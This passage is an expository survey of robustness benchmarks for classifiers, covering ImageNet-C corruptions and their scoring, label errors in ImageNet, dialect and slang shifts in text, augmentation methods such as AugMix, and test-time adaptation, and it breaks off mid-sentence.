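# Testing image classifiers on corrupted images and text classifiers on dialect and slang

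## What a robustness test changes and what it holds fixed

A robustness test measures how often a classifier is right when its inputs differ in kind from the ones it learned from. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. It learns from a training set, a large collection of examples that people have labelled with the right class. Researchers then score it on a test set of labelled examples that they held back from training. Usually both sets come from the same source, so a good score shows that the classifier works on more data of the same kind. The score is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles blurred photographs, or sentences in a dialect that the training set hardly contained.

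For images, the standard example is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that most work uses, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with one label per image. The organisers found the photographs by entering the class names, in several languages, into image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the class. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers often use the validation images as their test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments.

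Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the classifier's first choice is not the label, and top-1 accuracy is 100% minus that figure. Top-5 error counts a miss only if the label is not among the classifier's five best guesses. A network trained on ImageNet alone reaches 86.0% top-1 accuracy in *ViT-5* (2026), and one trained first on a much larger industrial collection reaches 89.3% in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026).

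### When the inputs change and the labels do not

A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model learned from and the kind it meets later. Data of the training kind is in-distribution, and anything else is out-of-distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, sorts shifts by splitting the probability of an input x and its label y into two factors:

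$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes which label is right for a given input. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, adding fog to a photograph of a pier changes the image, but the right label is still "pier".

The review also gives an example where the correct label changes. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Researchers often call this concept shift, and no classifier that sees only those three words can be right both times. Robustness tests therefore aim for covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same, so that a drop in accuracy can be attributed to the model. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses corrupted-image tests for this reason. Someone still has to check that the correct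 labels are the same, because changing the inputs often changes them unintentionally.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if it involves modifying existing images to test robustness, and natural if the test set contains only unmodified images. The same division works for text, where a program can rewrite sentences by rule or researchers can collect sentences that people wrote. A synthetic shift is precisely defined and easy to apply, and testers can compare each altered example with its original to measure exactly how much accuracy the alteration removes. A natural shift is closer to what a classifier will face in use, but several things usually change at once, such as the scenes, the lighting and the sort of object, and it can be hard to tell which one lowered accuracy.

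### Averages and the worst case

Write f for the classifier and D for the source of the examples. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that f gives the right label to an example from D:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed a companion measure. Let C be a collection of corruptions, meaning degradations such as blur, noise or fog that occur without an attacker, and let c(x) be the image x after corruption c. Corruption robustness is the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over the corruptions:

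$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy across corruptions, weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. A classifier with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 30% under three equally common corruptions has a corruption robustness of 60%. In practice, benchmark builders choose a list of corruptions and weight them all equally.

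Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most damaging small change. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation, in which δ is a change added to the pixels and b is a limit on its size:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Read literally, this picks one δ for all images, because the minimum stands outside the probability. Most work on adversarial attacks lets the attacker choose a fresh δ for each image. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, write it that way, with the maximum loss taken separately for every input. In terms of accuracy, their version becomes:

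$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \ \|\delta\|_p<b\big)$$

The worst-case measure still averages over images, but for each image it counts only the change that hurts the classifier most. If a classifier labels a picture correctly under 99 of 100 possible small changes, it scores 0.99 on that picture when averaged over the changes and 0 in the worst case. Rice and colleagues report that the worst case is usually criticized for giving too much weight to changes that rarely happen, and the average for overlooking small regions where the classifier does badly. They propose a scale between the two, calculated by raising the loss under each change to a power q, averaging the results, and taking the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the plain average, and as q grows it approaches the worst case.

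Training a network to resist adversarial changes does not always help it with corruptions. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and tested three networks trained to resist adversarial changes. These networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on the corrupted digits as an ordinary network did. Earlier work had found that adversarial training helps against corruptions on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, so the relation seems to depend on the data. Mu and Gilmer suspect that the defences rely on a shortcut specific to MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. At least one defence rounds each pixel to whichever is nearer, which removes small changes but does not correct a stripe or a rotation.

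Almost all the tests in the following sections are average-case tests, in which nobody chooses the fog or the dialect to make a particular model fail.

### Dialect and slang

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or community, with its own regular grammar, words and spellings. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I might could help you with that", which is heard in the southern United States, Australia and New Zealand, among other places. The paper also points out that the standard English test sets consist mainly of Standard American English, so a high score on them reflects performance on one variety.

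Changing the dialect of a sentence can leave its correct label unchanged, just as adding fog to an image does. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "We are better than before", which a speaker of African American Vernacular English may render as "We better than before". A sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive and negative, should label both versions positive. Other features of the dialect seem more likely to mislead a classifier. "He doesn't have a camera" can become "He don't have no camera", and a system that had learned only the rules of standard English might take the two negatives to cancel out, although speakers of the dialect mean a single negation.

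Slang consists of informal words and meanings that belong to a particular group, often for a short time. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares "that jacket is excellent" with "that jacket is blazing". The two sentences mean the same thing if the speaker is American, but in British slang "blazing" expresses anger. It is therefore less safe to assume that the label stays fixed when slang changes than when grammar does, since the meaning of a word can depend on who is using it. The same is true of dialect for some tasks, such as hate speech detection, where the label may depend on the community the post's author belongs to.

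### Five decisions

Anyone who builds a robustness test has to decide which shift to use, how to keep the labels correct, how strong to make the shift, how to have people check the result, and which score to report.

Mu and Gilmer report that they started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, choosing them for variety, realism and the ability to make current models fail, though one of them, a zigzag drawn across a digit, is not very realistic. The last criterion helps find weaknesses, but it excluded harmless corruptions, so the average across the 15 does not estimate how often a model will fail in use. Ziems and colleagues instead chose grammatical features that linguists had documented across regions and generations.

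A synthetic test inherits its labels from the original set, including the wrong ones. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to re-examine ImageNet's validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The ImageNet organisers had checked 1,500 of their test images by hand and found five errors. Part of the gap presumably comes from how thoroughly each team checked. Volkov and colleagues, for example, changed one label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, two nearly identical snakes, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Their count is also uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that their relabelling and an earlier one agree on only 86% of images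 about whether the original label is right. If about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a model with 89.3% accuracy on them must be getting credit for some answers that match a wrong label.

Label errors probably matter less when comparing a model's accuracy on clean and corrupted copies of the same images, since both copies carry the same errors. They matter a great deal when builders select images because models fail on them. Guo took the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong and found that 61% of those with a settled annotation were mislabelled. The error rate in such selections is not always so high. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network misclassified and that people then picked out as clear, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as for ImageNet.

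A corruption has to be strong enough to have a measurable effect without hiding the object. Mu and Gilmer set each corruption at one level that hurt the models but left the digit legible, while Hendrycks and Dietterich applied every corruption at five severities. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the object is often no longer visible. When that happens, the image no longer determines the answer, and the test is no longer one of covariate shift. In dialect tests, strength depends mostly on how densely the features occur. The rewritten sentences in *VALUE* contain dialect features in what Ziems and colleagues call "extremely high concentration", which may make them harder than most things a speaker would write.

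People have to confirm that the label is still correct and, ideally, that the altered input is realistic. The *MNIST-C* team inspected the images themselves. Ziems and colleagues collected three judgments from speakers of the dialect on each of 2,556 sentence pairs. With natural shifts, the new examples may also be harder for everyone. Taori and colleagues therefore concentrated on test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed, and they cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and on a newly collected version of it.

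The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Taori and colleagues give the hypothetical example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but the first loses less accuracy. Mean corruption error compares a model's errors with those of an older reference network. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it serves least well, such as one hospital or one community, and it can be low even when average accuracy is high.

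### What the model has already seen

All of this assumes that the shift is new to the model, but two common training methods complicate that assumption. One is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. Cropping and mirroring photographs are routine forms, and more elaborate recipes chain or blend several alterations. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow ordinary augmentation, but they discourage training on the corruptions in the test and want anyone who does so to disclose it. Mu and Gilmer's results support this advice, because the small network they tested mostly learned the particular corruptions it was trained on, and little of that carried over to a new one. When they trained the network further on all 31 of their corruptions, its average accuracy on those corruptions reached 98.0%. When they left one corruption out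 of training and tested on that one, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7% on average.

Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before finetuning it, or adapting it to a specific task. Language models are typically pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words. For images, *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that finetuning a pretrained model can give much better robustness than training from scratch. Taori and colleagues also found that using more training data was the most promising way to improve robustness, but it didn't work reliably. Some models trained on 100 times as much data as ImageNet contains were no more robust than expected from their ordinary accuracy.

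Developers pretrain many current models on hundreds of millions or billions of examples scraped from the web with little filtering. These very likely include foggy photographs and posts in many dialects, so a test that was out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet alone may not be for a newer model. Often only the developer can check, because the training data is not public. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume the training and test data differ without checking.

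## ImageNet-C: fifteen simulated corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by using a program to apply 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This produced 75 altered copies of each image, or 3.75 million in total.

Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise. Gaussian noise appears in photographs taken in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise consists of stray pixels that bit errors can cause. The four blurs are defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital corruptions are contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions.

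Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how well networks handle corruptions they have not met before. People do this easily, for example when a photo app introduces a new filter. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, partly because earlier experiments they cite found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds. Developers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and can tune their methods on four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

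Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images and is much quicker to run. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests models on five CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. One of the five is speckle noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for development.

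### How the program makes noise, blur and fog

The machine-learning library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the original code, with the settings for each severity. The program first rescales every colour value to lie between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise it then adds an independent random number to each value and cuts off whatever falls outside the range:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + \sigma z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

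The spread σ increases with severity, from 0.08 to 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. The noise almost never pushes a mid-grey value to either end of the range at the lowest severity, but it does so nearly one time in five at the highest.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a line through it. The line is 21 pixels long at severity 1 and 41 at severity 5, and the program picks its angle at random for each image. Everything smears by the same amount, whereas in a real photograph a passing car may smear while the street behind it stays sharp.

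Fog needs a random cloud pattern. The program starts from a coarse grid and fills in each midpoint with the average of its neighbours plus a random bump. It then halves the spacing, shrinks the bumps and repeats, until it has a value h between 0 and 1 for every pixel. With m as the brightest value in the image and a as the strength of the fog, the result is:

$$x' = (x + a h)\,\frac{m}{m+a}$$

The second factor keeps the foggy image within the original range of brightness and also reduces the contrast of the underlying scene. For an image with m = 1, the scene keeps 40% of its contrast at severity 1 (a = 1.5) and 25% at severity 5 (a = 3). Severities 3 and 4 use the same a and differ only in how patchy the fog is. The fog pattern doesn't depend on distance, so a nearby dog may disappear while the hills behind it stay clear.

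### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

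The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A network can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on all images, so there is a second score for how much worse it gets. It subtracts the clean error, meaning the error on unaltered images, from both halves of the fraction:

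$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

On images with Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rate averages 88.6% over the five severities. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, has a corruption error of 80 for this noise, so its average error rate is about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%. On clean images, the error rates are 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet, so ResNet-50's relative score is (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0/45.1, or about 104. ResNet-50 classifies more of the noisy images correctly, but noise adds slightly more percentage points to its error rate than to AlexNet's.

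### How much of the progress was robustness

The same pattern holds across the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is much better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that mCE improved mostly because general accuracy improved, and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet.

The table gives scores for five of the seven networks compared in the paper. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows how far each network's accuracy falls on average when the images are corrupted, as a share of its accuracy on clean images.

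| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 62 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 59 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 53 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 49 |

The last column gives a different comparison from the relative mCE. Corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average and ResNet-50's by about 37, so their relative scores are nearly equal. But AlexNet classified only 56.5% of the clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 loses a noticeably smaller share of its clean accuracy. The claim that robustness had barely changed therefore holds for percentage points but not for proportions, and neither measure is obviously the right one. A fairer test would compare ResNet-50 with other networks of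 the same clean accuracy.

Even in percentage points, the finding applies only to the networks in that comparison. DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output to many later layers, has a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but a lower mCE (73.4). Its relative mCE is 92.8. ResNeXt-50 has an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. Larger versions of these networks do better still. DenseNet-161 has an mCE of 66.4, and ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

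Other early remedies did not change the ResNet-50 design. Evening out the contrast of each image before classifying it lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Adding training images repainted in the style of other pictures, which made texture a less reliable clue, lowered it to 69.3. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) reports an mCE of 65.8 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection than the usual ImageNet. Pretraining reduced the corruption error from 77 to 54 on pixelation but only from 85 to 81 on elastic distortion. The lowest mCE on the leaderboard for ResNet-50 in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, a copy of the project page last updated in 2022, is 53.6, achieved by combining two augmentation recipes, DeepAugment and AugMix.

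Small differences on that leaderboard deserve some suspicion. One research team's own ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6 instead of 76.7, and this 3.9-point gap between two networks of the same design is larger than the gain from evening out the contrast.

### ImageNet-P and flickering predictions

A camera that watches a scene for a second should not see a dog, then a wolf, then a dog again. ImageNet-P, from the same paper, measures this kind of instability. It turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten perturbations, such as sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time, tilting it slightly or letting its brightness drift. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability under perturbation p is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes:

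$$\mathrm{FP}^{f}_{p} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left(f(x^{(i)}_{j}) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right)$$

Noise frames have no natural order, so each one is compared with the clean first frame. A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations.

When an image grows or shrinks gradually, ResNet-18 changes its prediction at 15.6% of the steps. ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate of 58.0. The networks rank differently here than on ImageNet-C. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). The flip rate is calculated without the labels, so it is only meaningful alongside an accuracy figure; a network that gave the same wrong answer at every step would have a flip rate of zero.

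Large vision models still show this kind of instability. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how far a perturbation moves a model's internal representation of an image. It finds that industry-scale models have limited robustness, which also hurts the systems built on them. Further training to bring the perturbed representation closer to the original improved robustness without making the models less useful.

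### How much the design choices matter

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives some corruptions more weight than others, but this hardly affects the mCE. A percentage point of error counts 1.6 times as much on brightness, where AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images, as on impulse noise, where it misclassifies 92.3%. Converting the published scores back into plain error rates gives an average of 61.0% for ResNet-50 and 78.9% for AlexNet. The ratio is 77.3%, close to ResNet-50's official mCE of 76.7%, and all seven networks rank in the same order as by mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do.

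The relative score is more fragile because it divides by AlexNet's *increase* in error, which is sometimes small. JPEG compression, for example, raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points. It raises the error of SqueezeNet, a very compact network, by about 40 points, which gives SqueezeNet a relative score of 229 on that corruption and raises its average.

Weighting all corruptions equally is a bigger problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 network on images with added Gaussian noise, then tested it on the eleven other corruptions they could get to run. Its average accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary network. Two of the eleven are also noise, and without them the gain shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.0. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast,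 so the ordinary network would be a better choice for a foggy harbour despite its lower average.

In the same paper, adversarial training improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and helped most with blur. But it cut accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%.

For this reason it helps when researchers report scores without the noise corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) does this, and shows that training on Gaussian noise still improved results on blur, weather and digital corruptions if the noise level was well chosen. One network in the paper was trained on exactly the five noise levels that ImageNet-C uses. It did worse on the non-noise corruptions than a network trained on a single well-chosen level.

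Hendrycks and Dietterich set the severities by hand, separately for each corruption, so severity 3 for one corruption has no fixed relation to severity 3 for another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared clean and corrupted images using three standard measures of image difference. They found that the five steps are unevenly spaced and that, for some corruptions, the measured damage does not rise steadily with severity. YAMLE's settings for elastic distortion suggest how this can happen. At severities 1 and 2, the program warps the whole picture, moving its reference points by up to 10% and 20% of the image's width. From severity 3 on, that limit drops to 2% and most of the damage comes from fine ripples, so the scale practically combines two different corruptions.

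Severity levels also differ between the versions for CIFAR-sized images and for ImageNet. Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10 in the CIFAR version, which is weaker than severity 2 in the ImageNet version. *CNS-Bench* (2025) avoids fixed levels by varying the strength of each shift continuously, but it covers only 100 ImageNet classes. Its shifts are mostly changes in style, background and objects that block the view, so it complements ImageNet-C rather than replacing it.

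Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which greatly changed the results of the noise test. Ford and colleagues compared these files with images corrupted in memory and left uncompressed. On Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, the ordinary Inception v3 was 40.3% accurate on the uncompressed images and 36.6% accurate on the files. The accuracy of the network trained on noise fell from 67.5% to 40.3%, so its advantage shrank from 27 points to less than 4. At the highest severity, its accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, although people can barely tell the two versions of the images apart.

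The noise-trained network had apparently learned to cope with noise of one precise texture, which compression altered. Real noisy photographs have usually been compressed too, so the saved compressed files may well be the more realistic test. But scores from the two versions are not comparable, and Taori and colleagues treat them as separate tests. The project page strongly recommends the saved files so that everyone tests on identical images. Versions that people generate themselves can also differ in other ways. YAMLE and PyPI's *imagecorruptions*, a package that extends the original functions to pictures of any size, both use a rewritten motion blur to avoid depending on another piece of software.

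### Closer to how cameras fail

3D Common Corruptions takes into account the depth of the scene, which the original effects ignore, so that fog, for example, hides distant objects more than near ones. If ImageNet-C measures general robustness, methods that improve results on it should also improve results on 3D Common Corruptions.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that a network's first layers represent corrupted images most consistently early in training and less consistently as training goes on. One of their remedies freezes those layers early. Another resets them to an earlier state partway through training and then lets them change only slowly. They tested MobileNetV2, a compact network, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Freezing lowered its mCE from 95.8 to 92.8 on the original corruptions and from 88.8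 to 87.8 on the 3D version, an improvement about a third as large. Both gains are small and come from one method on one network, so the ratio may not hold in general.

To address realism, Becker and colleagues sort corruptions by where in the making of an image the damage arises and by what it looks like. The damage can come from the environment, the sensor and lens, the processing and compression of the image, or its transfer through the rest of the system. The origin matters because a model that handles one kind of blur may fail on a similar-looking blur with a different cause. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and excessive smoothing by software can all produce similar blur, but defocus depends on how far away things are, motion blur depends on the shutter time, and smoothing is often the same everywhere.

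Their benchmark for object detection, in which a model has to locate objects as well as name them, puts this into practice. It applies 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 that imitate camera or system failures to 5,000 photographs. "Gaussian blur" appears in both of the first two groups with different settings, so the same name and severity number stand for different amounts of blur. The taxonomy makes such mismatches visible, but it does not make any single corruption more realistic. Becker and colleagues also caution that their measures of damage describe how much an image changed, not how hard it is to recognise.

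### Models that adapt while the test is running

In most work on ImageNet-C, the network is fixed before testing. In test-time adaptation, the network keeps adjusting to the test images without using their labels. A common method is entropy minimisation, which changes the network's weights so that its predictions on these images become more confident. Researchers hope that after processing a few hundred foggy images, the network will have adapted to fog.

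Such methods risk making the network more confident without making it more accurate. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran one such method, TENT, on the Gaussian noise images of CIFAR-10-C. Calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right, tripled during adaptation. The noise stayed the same throughout, so a changing environment did not cause the increase.

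Nam and colleagues estimate confidence differently. They slightly alter the overall statistics of an image's features inside the network, which roughly correspond to its visual style, and count how often the prediction stays the same. If the prediction changes easily, they lower the confidence. This doesn't correct wrong predictions, but it reduced calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by an average of 13 percentage points across their tests compared with conventional corrections.

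Scores with adaptation also measure something different from the original scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for testing "a pre-existing network" on corruptions that are new to it. An adapting network has already processed other images with the same corruption before it reaches most of the test images. This is much more like a fixed camera on a foggy day than a website where strangers upload one photograph each.

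### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Large pretrained models now score far better on ImageNet-C than the networks of 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model with seven billion parameters that learned from images without labels or captions. Its developers froze its weights, trained a simple classifier on top using ImageNet, and compared it with other large models tested the same way. DINOv3 scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The next best, PEcore, scored 22.7, and the rest ranged from 24.1 to 40.0.

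DINOv3's clean error is 11.6%. Corruption adds an average of about 4 percentage points to that if 19.6 is an mCE, or 8 if it is a plain error rate. Either increase is far below the 35 points for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50, so the finding that robustness had barely changed no longer holds for the best models. The comparison is rough because DINOv3 used 512-by-512-pixel images and the ResNet-50 leaderboard uses 224 by 224, but resolution seems unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

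Clean accuracy has also become a poor guide to performance on corrupted images. In 2019, networks with similar clean errors had fairly similar corruption errors. In the DINOv3 comparison, SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%) but much worse on corrupted ones, with a score of 30.0.

More training data does not explain these gains by itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives ImageNet-C scores for many CLIP models, which learn by matching web images to their captions. The scores rise with severity, so lower is again better. A plain ResNet-50 averages 39.3. A smaller CLIP model trained on 400 million web images scores 38.4, hardly any better, and a similar one trained on two billion scores 37.5. Larger CLIP models score between 21.7 and 28.9. A large model trained only on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet, with no web-scale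 collection, scores 21.3. In this comparison, model size appears to matter more than the number of images.

Progress with ResNet-50 itself is slower. Yang and colleagues report that the ordinary network classifies 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly, which agrees with the 61% average error implied by the 2019 figures. Resetting the early layers raises accuracy to 43.1%, and adding an improved training recipe raises it to 46.5%. The older combination of DeepAugment and AugMix has an mCE of 53.6, which implies an accuracy of roughly 58%. However, that combination relied on heavily altered training images, and the training data of the large 2025 models may include similar images from the web, so a low error on these 15 corruptions does not show how a model would handle other corruptions.

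## ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C: corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar

A network can score well on ImageNet-C because it handles damaged images in general, or because its training images resembled the damaged ones in the test. Only the general ability would help with corruptions that aren't in the test. Researchers have built two benchmarks to separate these explanations. ImageNet-C-bar (2021) tests networks trained on deliberately altered images, and LAION-C (2025) tests networks trained on web-scale data.

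### Three ways of altering the training images

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, started from a known problem, which is that networks tend to memorise whatever fixed alteration they train on. More variety helps, but applying many alterations in a row soon wrecks the picture. Their method makes three altered copies of each photograph and blends them. Each copy goes through one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colours. The program then blends the copies using random weights that add up to 1, and blends the result with the original image x:

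$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, a_i(x)$$

Here a_i is the i-th chain of operations, w_i is its weight, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. By default every value of m is equally likely, so the original photograph makes up half the blend on average and the object usually stays recognisable.

AugMix also adds a penalty for inconsistent answers. The program makes two blends of each photograph and compares the class probabilities that the network gives for the original (p₀) and for the blends (p₁ and p₂). With M as the average of the three, the penalty is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

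$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big)$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is zero only if the network gives all three pictures the same probabilities. For one network on CIFAR-10-C, blending alone reduced the error from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

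AugMix excluded operations that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. Even so, training with AugMix reduced ResNet-50's corruption error most on contrast, from 79 to 58, and motion blur, from 84 to 66. Averaging several shifted copies of a picture lowers its contrast and blurs its edges, so excluding an operation may not keep its effect out of the training images.

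*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) introduces Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise inside a randomly placed square of a training image. It combines two older methods. Adding noise to the whole image helps a network with noisy pictures but tends to lower its accuracy on clean ones. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, can help on clean pictures but not on noisy ones. With a very large square, Patch Gaussian adds ordinary noise over the whole picture, and with very strong noise in a small square, it comes close to Cutout. Lopes and colleagues chose the square's size and the noise's strength by testing on Gaussian noise, while requiring a minimum accuracy on clean images.

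Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's corruptions, though, and most of Patch Gaussian's gain comes from noise. On a version of ImageNet-C with 12 uncompressed corruptions, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's average error by 12.8% relative to ordinary training. Without the three noise corruptions, the reduction was only 3.1%, which implies a reduction of about 40% on noise alone.

DeepAugment produces distortions that are harder to name. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) passed each training photograph through a network that outputs images while randomly changing the network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or flipping their signs. The output is a distorted but recognisable version of the photograph. They made one distorted copy of the training set with a network for compressing images and another with a network for enlarging them,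 then trained on both copies and the originals. They did not choose the types of changes carefully, and they found that even an untrained network with random weights can produce useful distortions.

### Measuring how close the training comes to the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether it is enough to remove the overlapping operations. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained several networks on one basic alteration each, overlaying altered copies as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Training on colour changes gave no improvement over an ordinary network. The networks trained on geometric alterations did much better; a picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks a lot like a blurred one.

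To study this properly, they needed a way to measure the distance between two alterations. They took a network trained on ordinary images and read off its last hidden layer, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x) describing what the network detects. They then described an alteration t by the average change it causes in those numbers over a fixed set S of images:

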